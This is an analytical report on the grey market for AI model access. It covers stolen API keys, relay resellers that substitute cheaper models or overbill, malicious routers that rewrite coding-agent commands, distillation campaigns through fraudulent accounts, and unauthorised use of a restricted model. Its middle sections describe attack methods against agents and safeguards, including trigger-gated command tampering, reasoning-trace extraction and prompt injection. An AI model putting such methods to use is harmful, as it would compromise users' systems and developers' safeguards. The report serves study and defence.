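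Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented. It kept the images, the prompts and the celebrities' names out of its filings to protect the victims, so outsiders can't check the number. Three of the seven users in the complaint don't appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules, and may just have wanted a cheap image generator.

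The group's supply extended beyond Azure. Yuen allegedly adapted the proxy for Google's cloud, using what looked like stolen Google keys. Krysiak's and Tấn's versions could reach models from several other companies.

The complaint makes seven legal claims:

- unauthorised access to computers, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking
- getting around a technical lock on copyrighted work, where the work is Microsoft's software and the lock is its system of keys
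- supplying others with tools for getting around that lock
- false designation of origin, a trademark claim, because the images contained hidden data naming Microsoft as their source
- racketeering
- trespass to chattels, here meaning interference with Microsoft's computers
- interference with its customers' contracts

A complaint is one party's account, which no court has tested when it is filed. Microsoft also had a legal reason to describe a well-organised group, since a racketeering claim requires a continuing enterprise. The evidence might equally fit a looser collection of hobbyists who shared software and keys. Microsoft's documents don't quite agree on the important question of how the defendants got the keys. The blog post says the group collected exposed credentials from public sources, but the complaint says nobody knows exactly how the defendants got all the keys. The description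 of the software is easier to check, because the complaint gives the addresses of the public code repositories.

Early in the case, the court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on. A judge granting such an injunction has to find that the plaintiff is likely to win, but does not have to find that the allegations are true. Microsoft dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating any criminal case, and said it was preparing referrals to police in the US and abroad.

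After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, people in the group's chat channels began guessing at each other's identities. Some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members. One anonymous email claimed that a single proxy had more than 3,500 users, which would make it a sizeable business if true.

This reaction shows that the members were alarmed, and Microsoft presents it as evidence that lawsuits deter. However, Microsoft said in its complaint that replacing the stolen keys had ended their use in September 2024, three months before the lawsuit, and that the defendants would probably start again if they got more keys.

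### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

In December 2025 and January 2026, Pillar Security, another security company, observed the supply side of a similar business using decoys that imitated AI endpoints left open by their owners. Techzine's *First large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that the decoys received 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day.

Pillar gave the name Operation Bizarre Bazaar to three connected operations behind part of this traffic. The first scanned the internet for exposed endpoints. The second used machines linked to a marketplace called silver.inc to send test requests and check that the endpoints worked. The third was the marketplace itself, which sold discounted access to models from more than 30 providers.

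The 35,000 sessions came from everyone who attacked the decoys, including a separate campaign looking for Model Context Protocol servers, so the figure greatly overstates the activity known to come from Bizarre Bazaar alone. The decoys could record the scanning and testing directly, but the claim that silver.inc sold what the scanners found seems to depend on links between its machines and theirs, since a marketplace doesn't publish where each customer's answers come from.

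Unit 42 calls such resellers "transfer stations" and estimates that they can make tens of millions of API calls a day, which would cost the keys' owners hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### Why people buy

Resellers often charge less than the developer. This matters most to students, independent researchers and others who have no company paying their bills.

Location is another common reason people buy resold access. OpenAI doesn't offer direct API access in China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic prohibits sales in regions it doesn't support. Even where a model is on sale, a buyer may not have a payment card the developer accepts.

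Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for resellers in scientific research. They began with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. Of the 92 projects that used a language model API, 21 sent requests to what the team calls a shadow API, a service that sells access through its own credentials without disclosing where it gets the models. The team then searched GitHub for the same addresses and found 17 such services in 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China where developers restrict access. The market therefore includes respectable users with ordinary purposes as well as people like the users in Microsoft's complaint.

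Other buyers want to get around a ban or stay anonymous, which is possible because a reseller's customers don't need an account with the developer. This would have suited Storm-2139's users, because Microsoft can suspend customers who repeatedly make prohibited content. Anonymity also helps those who use networks of proxies to copy a model. Customers are anonymous only to the developer, though, and the reseller can read everything they send and receive.

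Many customers just want the conveniences that companies get from running their own gateways. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) also mentions having a fallback when one model fails. These customers may never think they are buying from a grey market, and often they aren't.

### Discounts, broken contracts and stolen keys

Buying access from a third party can be lawful, as with the cloud platforms and OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues did not count such services.

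Other resellers pay for their accounts but let strangers use them, which usually breaks the developer's terms. For example, the customer agreement quoted in Microsoft's complaint forbids customers to rent or lend the service. This wrong differs from selling access through stolen keys because no outside customer gets an unexpected bill. Low prices can also have innocent explanations. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions promotions, greater efficiency and different account arrangements.

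Testing a reseller's answers is a good way to detect mislabelled models but is nearly useless for detecting stolen keys. The reseller attaches the provider's key after the buyer's request arrives, so the buyer sees only an answer, a model name and a token count, all of which the reseller can alter. A stolen Claude key produces genuine Claude answers, so a reseller using stolen keys can pass every quality test. A reseller that lawfully buys access to a cheap model and sells it as Claude should fail.

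Public records are weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals with no clear identity ran 15 of the 17 shadow APIs and that only one service had a valid company registration in China. Four of the services have since closed. Anonymous owners are harder to hold responsible, but their anonymity isn't evidence that their keys are stolen, because someone who only breaks a developer's resale rules also has good reason to hide.

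Resellers also buy from each other. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes a chain in which a developer buys from a seller on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. That seller buys from a larger aggregator, which uses OpenRouter to reach the company running the model. The developer sees only the Taobao seller. A reseller in the middle of such a chain could sell stolen access without knowing it.

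The model's developer is much better placed to trace the account behind resold access. An auditor could send a unique phrase through a reseller and ask the developer which account it arrived under. The account's owner could then confirm whether they had agreed to the use. This test would need the developer's cooperation, and a long chain of resellers might require the help of several companies.

### Planting access for resellers to take

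Researchers can also plant access where resellers look for it, as Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) did in two experiments in *Your Agent Is Mine*. In one, they leaked an OpenAI key in Chinese forums and chat groups popular with people who run routers, the paper's term for services that pass requests on to models. Strangers used the key for 100 million tokens of GPT-5.4, including more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers could not tell from the log whether a router's operator had used the key or somebody else had found it first.

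The other experiment gives clearer evidence. The team set up its own decoy relays (servers that forward requests to a model) with weak passwords or known flaws. According to Crosley, strangers from 147 internet addresses tried to get in more than 40,000 times. Other people's relay services then began sending their users' traffic through the decoys. This traffic totalled about 2 billion tokens and included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines.

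Nobody had permission to route traffic through these decoys, so the traffic is direct evidence that some services in the relay market run on other people's access. The experiment doesn't show how common such services are or how much of the traffic came from paying customers, since many routers are free. The users probably didn't know that their requests were going to a university team's servers. Their 440 sessions exposed 99 credentials, and in 401 of the sessions the agent was set to run commands without asking first. Anyone who controlled a relay on the path could have made those agents run harmful commands.

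### Whether buyers get the model they paid for

Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 shadow APIs in depth, comparing eight models on each with the developers' own services. They fingerprinted each model by sending it selected questions and comparing its style of answering with that of known models. Of the 24 combinations of API and model, 11 failed the fingerprint test and another three differed substantially from the official model.

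On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers. The similar scores suggest a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier. The resellers may have sold a different model under Gemini's name, but different settings or hidden instructions can also lower a score. A fingerprint match is only probabilistic, so the researchers accuse a service of deception only when its fingerprint matched a specific other model. Even if no one intended to deceive, a paper that tested Gemini through a reseller may report results that don't reflect the model Google serves.

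Those tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Wu and colleagues tested newer ones, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 20 relays. Half of the relays charged less than the developers, and the rest charged the same or more. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and that cheaper models tended to get wrong. They asked each question five times through the relay and through the official service, and flagged a relay if the difference in accuracy looked too large to be due to chance.

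The team flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten others. The largest gap was for Opus 5, which answered all the questions correctly through Anthropic but only 41% of them through one cheap relay. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so this is suggestive evidence that cheap relays are worse. The sample wasn't random, and the team had expanded it after a trial run with low-price services.

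A second round of tests, eleven to eighteen days later, covered 35 of the 36 combinations of relay and model. Seven had gained or lost a flag. One relay that charged the official price passed the first round for Astra but failed the second, when some of its answers said that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded. Other attempts at the same questions were correct. The relay may have been sending some requests to an older model, which a buyer who tested only once could easily miss.

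Passing the test is also weak evidence of honesty. The researchers simulated a reseller that secretly replaces some of Astra's answers with those of a cheaper model, either Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna:

| Share of answers replaced | Flagged if the substitute is Haiku 4.5 | Flagged if it is GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 0% |
| 25% | 100% | 4% |
| 50% | 100% | 78% |
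| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A reseller that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with Luna's would almost always pass the audit. These figures may overstate how well the audit detects substitution, because the researchers chose the questions using answers from some of the same cheap models.

### Extra tokens and early warnings

A reseller can also overcharge without changing the model by billing for extra tokens, which can cancel out a discount on the price per token. For one question, OpenAI's service counted 36 input tokens, while three relays counted more than 4,400. Across the study, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more tokens per request than the official service. They may have added long hidden instructions to each request or inflated the count. Wu and colleagues could check only one of the five against changes in the account balance, and that relay did charge for the extra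 tokens.

Another relay disabled three of the testers' keys, each after the model refused an answer on safety grounds. Wu and colleagues don't know the reason, but the operator may have been trying to protect its own accounts from a ban. If so, some resellers may enforce a developer's rules more strictly than their customers expect.

The 20 relays had English-language websites and took cards or PayPal, with deposits of no more than $15. The audit left services that require cryptocurrency or invitations for other researchers to test. Sellers of stolen access seem more likely to be among those services, so the results describe the more reputable resellers better than businesses like Jet Night.

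### Routers that steal from their users

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers from sellers on Taobao, the second-hand site Xianyu and Shopify stores, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment and executed every command that came back. The requests contained decoy AWS keys and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet.

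Nine routers, one paid and eight free, changed commands so that they would install or run an attacker's code. Someone used decoy AWS keys sent through each of 17 routers, some of which may be among those nine; according to Crosley, all 17 were free. The operator of one free router, or someone with access to its traffic, emptied the wallet, which held less than $50.

Two of the nine routers hid what they were doing. One behaved properly for the first 50 requests. The other changed commands only when the agent was running without asking for approval and the project used the programming language Rust or Go. The researchers may have missed other routers with triggers that their tests didn't set off.

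Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found no confirmed malicious additions in 3,332 answers about code and software setup. Their relays came from a more respectable part of the market, but their test was also less demanding. They sent single requests without secrets and never ran the returned commands, so they could have missed a router that tampers only in long sessions or when a request contains a valuable credential. The two studies are compatible, and neither gives a rate for the whole market.

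A customer has no good way to check for tampering. Liu and colleagues found no major developer that signs the commands its models return, and without a signature the customer's program can't tell whether a router has changed them. In the team's tests, a filter that allowed downloads only from approved sources stopped every simple attack and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands, but an attacker who knew about the filter got past it every time. Signatures would not stop a router from copying secrets, because it can read the request before the model does.

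### Two million prompts with traceable secrets

HD Moore of the security company Dragos and his team put traceable secrets in two million prompts to find out who reads prompts after a customer sends them. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports that they found three breaches of providers, theft of prompts, and services that ignored customers' requests not to store data.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* that, between July and November 2026, the team sent each secret in only one prompt to one provider. The secrets included AWS keys for empty accounts, server passwords, web addresses and references to private code repositories. Moore controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use a secret, so he could match each attempt to the provider that had received the prompt.

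BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* that strangers opened the web addresses and used the AWS keys. The use of a key is the stronger evidence, because a security scanner might open an unfamiliar web address automatically, while someone who tries an unfamiliar password or AWS key is at least testing whether it works.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that intruders had broken into at least three companies that run models for others, the first by mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos contacted them. Resellers had also been reading prompts and passing them to companies that should not have received them. Some of the leaked prompts had been sent with a zero data retention setting, which asks the provider not to keep the text.

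On 22 November, OpenRouter removed three providers from its platform and stopped listing 125 endpoints as eligible for zero data retention. It also notified customers who might have been affected. OpenRouter reported that nobody had broken into its own systems. OpenRouter's actions, like Google's response to the exposed Gemini keys, give Moore's findings more weight.

The experiment can't give a reliable rate of theft. Someone who copies prompts to train a model, or to read a company's plans, has no reason to try the passwords in them, so a password may have leaked even if nobody uses it. A match to one provider doesn't always identify the culprit either, since that provider may have passed the prompt to another company. Most tests of resellers detect only changes in the answer, so they miss a company that copies a prompt and returns a perfect answer. This experiment can detect such copying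 if someone tries the passwords.

### Many customers behind one key

Customers of an honest reseller can also reveal information to each other through prompt caching. Model companies often save the work they have done on the beginning of a long prompt and charge less if the same text arrives again. They keep different customers' caches apart, but a reseller may send thousands of customers' requests through one provider account, which makes them look like a single customer.

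Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, used two reseller accounts under their control to test whether one customer could detect that another had already sent the same text. They sent a long random text from the first account and then from the second. If the response to the second account reported cached tokens, this would show that someone else had already sent the text. They then sent the text again from the first account to confirm that the cache was working, and sent an unrelated text from the second to rule out false reports.

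None of the five open-source gateways in the study gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. When two customers shared a credential, all five gateways leaked cache information between them, whether the provider was OpenAI or Anthropic. On OpenRouter, the team found the same leak in 12 of the 28 model listings it tested. These 12 accounted for about a third of the token volume the team sampled from.

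The leak usually reveals little. An attacker who already has a copy of a company's secret instructions could confirm that someone is using them, but wouldn't learn who. Recovering text the attacker doesn't already have is much harder. On one live route, the team recovered eight consecutive pieces of a planted text by guessing them one at a time, but those pieces contained only 16 bits of information in total. Sun and colleagues estimate that separating customers' private text while still sharing the public parts of prompts would raise costs by 1.7–2.5%.

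Resellers can't always solve the problem by opening more accounts. Anthropic separates caches by workspace on its own service and allows an organisation 100 workspaces, so a reseller with more than 100 customers has to make some of them share a workspace or add its own separation. Pooling is therefore normal in lawful resale and is weak evidence that a key is stolen. It also makes enforcement harder, because when one of a reseller's customers breaks the rules, the model developer may have to either rely on the reseller to find that person or cut off everyone who uses the account.

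## Model companies' disclosures of fraudulent accounts and restricted-model access

The company that runs a model can compare all of its accounts, whereas a victim's logs cover only one account and a test of a reseller shows only the answers it returns. The company may therefore notice that hundreds of seemingly unrelated accounts share payment details or send nearly the same questions. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclosed some of what they had noticed, much of it about unauthorised access that didn't involve stolen customer keys.

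### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, on the answers until it responds in much the same way. The teacher can also grade the student's attempts. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, told Bloomberg that Anthropic also uses distillation to improve its models, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* ("Kimi accused of having Claude answer for it, casting doubt on China's AI independence") (林, 2026).

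Distilling another company's model without permission usually breaks that company's terms, but the API access itself may be legitimate, as it is in cases that Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes. Most of the campaigns that Anthropic describes involve fraud as well as unauthorised distillation. All the laboratories Anthropic accuses are Chinese, and it does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

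A model's reasoning trace, the working it writes out before its final answer, is often the best training material because it includes every step of a solution and not just the result. Google and Anthropic therefore show customers only a summary of the trace, and many of the campaigns tried to get the full version.

### The accusations of February 2026

OpenAI and Google both spoke out on 12 February. OpenAI sent a US House committee a memo accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling American models with "new, obfuscated methods", Taipei Times (2026) reported. According to The News International, OpenAI had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees developing ways to access its models through third-party routers that hid the source of the requests. DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters.

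Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to copy its abilities in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the attempt as it happened. Google attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world without naming any, so its statement does not suggest that only Chinese laboratories make them.

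Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations.

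A single request in such a campaign can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any business might send. Tens of thousands of variations on that prompt, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all aimed at the same narrow skill, are much harder to explain as legitimate use. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and synchronised their requests.

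To identify the companies behind the traffic, Anthropic compared IP addresses and the technical details sent with each request. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is weak evidence of who was responsible, since many customers want the newest model. Anthropic's identification relies mainly on records that only it and its partners can examine.

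The laboratories reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access from large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Many of the accounts may also have served ordinary buyers, so the number of accounts is a poor measure of any laboratory's effort.

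### Claude answering for another model

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) raised the number of accused laboratories to seven and gave much larger counts:

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
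| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| SenseTime | not accused | no count |

The totals are misleading because they cover very different periods. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

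Anthropic's earlier figure for Alibaba was much lower. ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026) reports that, in a June letter to US senators, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is an average of 640,000 a day. Alibaba would have had to average about 2.3 million a day after that to reach 151 million by the end of July. That is possible because Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million a day, but Anthropic may also have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after writing the letter.

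Anthropic also accused Moonshot of forwarding almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showing the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. Moonshot allegedly saved at least some of the exchanges for training. The requests came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Each account sent an average of fewer than six of these requests a day, about as many as a light user might. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, its accounts averaged around 850 a day. A company that checked accounts individually would probably miss Moonshot's, though it might catch Alibaba's.

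DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected customers who used its models through coding tools. People can therefore use Claude without authorisation and not know it. The forwarded requests contained customers' secrets, including working credentials for a Russian government database and several Chinese companies' systems.

Anthropic has better evidence of where the requests came from than of what the customers knew. Anthropic calls the forwarding silent but admits that it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers. It also cannot directly see what appears on a Kimi user's screen, though it could infer that the user saw Claude's answer if a later request contained that answer followed by the user's reply.

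Banning accounts does little against some of the other practices in the report. SenseTime's training data included conversations with Claude that it bought from data vendors, which it could do without an account. MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company that did not disclose the connection. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic concludes that MiniMax built it to collect customers' conversations. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched to another. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that they belonged to a proxy service rather than to one laboratory.

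### Whether outsiders can check the accusations

Two days before Anthropic's September report, the NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the six as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Anthropic accused all of them except StepFun. The agencies may have their own intelligence, but they probably also used data from American AI companies, so the advisory and Anthropic's report aren't fully independent. The advisory's strongest claim about the Chinese government's role is that the campaigns were "likely with Chinese government awareness".

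An earlier government accusation is harder to support. In July, Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers objected that there was no evidence for this (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic's September report says Moonshot's campaign targeted its Opus models, a different line, so it supports the general claim that Moonshot distilled Claude but not the claim about Fable.

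The accused companies have said very little. Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek did not reply to Bloomberg's questions, which 林 notes arrived outside office hours. China's commerce ministry called the US government's accusations groundless and said the United States was trying to monopolise AI. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, quotes Tian Feng, who argued that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold China back. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its list of accused companies less than three months later. None of these replies addresses the technical evidence, but the companies' silence isn't an admission, because they would have trouble rebutting account records they haven't seen.

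Anthropic has reasons to make the problem look serious, since it competes with the laboratories it accuses and supports limits on selling advanced chips to China. In its February post, it argues that distillation strengthens the case for those limits. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a concern that treating distillation as theft could in practice restrict freely downloadable models, including ones whose developers never distilled anything. Fortune (2026) contrasts Anthropic's complaint with the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright case over its own training data.

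The disclosures are embarrassing for Anthropic because they show that people it had banned from using Claude ran thousands of accounts and at times sent millions of requests a day. A company inventing a threat would probably choose one that made its own controls look better. Researchers have also independently confirmed parts of Anthropic's claims. Their audits of the resale market found services that run on other people's access and pass on their customers' prompts. Large-scale distillation through proxy services therefore seems likely to be real, but the exact counts and some of the attributions depend on trusting Anthropic. An independent auditor with access to the account records could check both.

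Even accurate counts wouldn't show how much the student models gained. Anthropic found in its experiments that distillation can greatly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so ten times as many exchanges don't necessarily bring ten times the benefit. The US advisory calls distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies develop models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's whole AI sector.

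### The access to Claude Mythos Preview

According to The Next Web, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic planned to let a limited number of companies test it. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) states that a handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorised access on the day of the announcement and then used the model regularly. Bloomberg broke the story two weeks later.

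According to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, one member of the group worked as an outside contractor for Anthropic and already had some access. The group guessed where the model was, using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training data. If this account is right, someone with a contractor's login only had to find the correct location and didn't need to break into Anthropic's central systems. That suggests the environment did not separately check whether each user had approval for Mythos, although the published reports don't describe its permission settings.

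The evidence that the group had access is good. Bloomberg based its story on documents and a person familiar with the matter, who provided screenshots and a live demonstration (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The claim that the group did not use Mythos for cybersecurity is much weaker, because it comes from the same source. Anthropic could test that claim if the vendor's environment logged the prompts.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its core systems. In that statement, Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that the group had used Mythos inside the vendor's environment. According to Fortune, the group still had access when the story came out.

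In September, Anthropic reported that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5. This is consistent with the April reports, in which a small group got past the access restriction with an insider's help but used the model for its own purposes rather than to distil it. The September report suggests that limiting a model to approved organisations makes mass copying harder, since a proxy service can't open thousands of accounts for it.

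### How trust passes to whoever holds the account

A model developer checks a customer once or occasionally, records the result on the customer's account, and then decides what to allow based on the account.

Suppose a bank's security team applies to use Mythos. Anthropic confirms that the bank exists and has a good reason to look for weaknesses in software, then approves its account. Later, an intruder steals a login from one of the bank's contractors. Anthropic's servers accept the intruder's requests because they come from an approved account. The intruder can now use a model with fewer cyber safeguards than the public version, without having to trick it into ignoring safeguards.

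Misuse monitoring is also less likely to catch the intruder. A request to find a flaw in software might look suspicious from a new account registered to a bakery, but the bank's team sends such requests every day. If Anthropic does notice something, it will suspect the bank first, and banning the account would also cut off the bank's defenders. An intruder is easier to notice if they ask for something the bank would never want, or work at odd hours from an unfamiliar address.

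Regional bans have a similar weakness. They are based on an account's apparent location, so Moonshot's requests got through on accounts that seemed to belong to people in Singapore and Japan.

### Identity checks

When Anthropic's systems detect signs of abuse, such as resale or use from China, Russia or Iran, they can require the user to verify their identity, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail, according to its September report. In February, it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Such programmes appeal to fraudsters because they may give an account benefits or trust that an ordinary new customer doesn't get.

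Checking only suspicious accounts means that most customers don't have to prove who they are. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. But an account that doesn't look suspicious goes unchecked, and the proxy services that Anthropic describes avoid suspicion by using false identities, disposable email addresses, and connections that appear to come from ordinary homes.

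Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many accounts it has asked for identification, how many failed the check, or how many impostors passed, so outsiders can't tell how well the checks work. Large pools of fraudulent accounts got past sign-up, but some of their users may never have faced a document check, so this doesn't show that anyone defeated one. The best evidence of attempts to beat stronger checks comes from Amazon's decoy records, which show failed deepfake attacks on cryptocurrency exchanges.

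Even a perfect identity check establishes only who was present when it took place. Someone, such as an insider, can pass it honestly and hand over the login afterwards. Repeating the check, especially when an account's behaviour changes, would reduce this problem. A check on a company can also succeed without revealing who controls it. MiniMax's shell company had no obvious link to MiniMax, so its registration papers might well have looked normal. To find out who controls a company, the developer would have to investigate its owners, which is practical for a few dozen approved organisations but not for millions of ordinary customers.

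Safeguards that apply to every account don't depend on knowing who the user is. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers tried to distil the cyber abilities of its Fable model but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. The safeguards worked even against fraudulent accounts, but the researchers then moved to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Anthropic has since stopped new API accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation that Claude's reasoning depends on. Such edits are a common way to get the model to reveal that reasoning.

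CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, considers the current defences against distillation insufficient. The US advisory suggests that developers secretly give slightly altered answers to customers they suspect of distillation. This could make stolen answers less useful for training, but The Next Web warns that honest customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers without knowing it. The risk is greatest on proxy services, where one account may carry both a laboratory's distillation requests and those of a scientist testing the model for a paper.

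## Tests of credential controls

Vetting a customer does little good if someone else obtains the credential for the approved account. Both the customer and the issuer (the company that created the credential and checks it on every request) can reduce that risk. They can act when the credential is new, while programs store and use it, after it becomes public, and when nobody needs it any more.

### One narrow key for each program

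Security guides recommend least privilege, which means giving a credential only the permissions its program needs. The insurer's claims program only needs to send text to Claude. If its key can't read stored files or create other keys, the program still works, and someone who steals the key can't do those things either.

A leaked key is easier to trace and revoke if each program has its own. If 40 programs share a key and it leaks, the owner can't easily tell which program leaked it, and revoking it stops all 40, which gives the owner a good reason to delay.

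The unused restricted decoy keys in the Stony Brook experiment are weak evidence that narrow permissions deter thieves. But the main benefit of narrow permissions doesn't depend on deterrence, because the server refuses a forbidden request from anyone. A bigger problem is that owners often don't know what their keys allow. When Demir and colleagues warned website owners about exposed keys, some replied that the keys were safe to publish, and several of them were wrong. One developer of firmware for the radio transmitters in drones and toys said that an exposed key could only read public code, then checked and found that it gave full access to the code.

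### A vault instead of the code

A vault, or secret manager, is a service that stores credentials and passes them to programs at run time. The code contains only the credential's name, so publishing the code does not expose the credential.

*It Should Be Easy but* (Neil, Mungara and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 study in which 21 computer science students used a secrets vault for the first time. Nearly all of them had handled secrets at a company. They first had to move a secret from a Python file into one of three commercial vaults and read it back. All of them managed this, in 11 minutes on average. Then they had to make the vault pass the secret to the program. This takes one command, but three of the 21 failed to find it in 30 minutes, and 16 turned from the official instructions to other websites or workarounds.

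The sample was small, and the researchers banned AI assistants, which many programmers would now consult first. The results probably reflect the quality of the vaults' manuals in 2024 more than how hard a vault is to use today. They do fit an earlier survey, *Pushed by Accident* (2022), in which 30.3% of developers had experienced a leak. The survey suggests that small teams may skip vaults because setting them up and learning them takes effort.

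A vault also stops protecting a key once it passes the key to a program. The students' vaults passed secrets as environment variables, and the malware in the March LiteLLM packages collected environment variables.

### Keeping keys out of an agent's context

AI agents can also leak keys, because anything a model reads may end up in its answers, logs or saved conversations. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents. Of the skills that leaked credentials, 80.5% did so by exposing information. The paper attributes this to agent software that captures whatever a program prints and adds it to the model's context. A debugging line that prints a key can therefore put it into the conversation.

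Researchers at Corvic AI tested a way to keep API keys out of an AI agent's code in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, using their own company's vault. The agent's code gets the name of a connection, such as GitHub, but never the key. When the code sends a request to GitHub's address, the vault adds the key after the code can no longer access the request.

On 27 September 2026, the researchers ran a fixed set of probes inside the isolated environment where the agent's code runs, once with a connection to GitHub and once with a connection to FRED, a database of economic statistics. They had written down the expected result of each probe beforehand. Some probes searched for the key in the environment variables, in 12 common file locations and in the outgoing request as the code saw it. Others tested whether the vault would attach the key in the wrong place, by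 sending requests to unrelated services and to "echo" websites, which return whatever they receive. One request to GitHub had to succeed, because an environment with no working connection would have passed all the other tests.

All 16 probes gave the expected result. The FRED connection didn't work, because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request. The researchers scored this separately, as a functional fault rather than a security fault. The failure also weakens the FRED half of the evidence, because no FRED request showed that the vault was attaching a working key.

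Sixteen probes in one product can't show how often such a vault would fail. The researchers didn't test redirects, which might carry a request and its key to another address. They also didn't try to manipulate a model, which an attacker can do by hiding instructions in text the agent reads (prompt injection). The vault wouldn't stop a manipulated agent from misusing its connections, because an agent that can't see the insurer's Claude key can still send a million requests with it. The researchers' risk ratings, which are expert judgements rather than experimental measurements, reflect this. On a scale up to 25, they lowered the risk of users pasting keys into prompts from 25 to 4, but the risk of connections having too many permissions only from 20 to 15.

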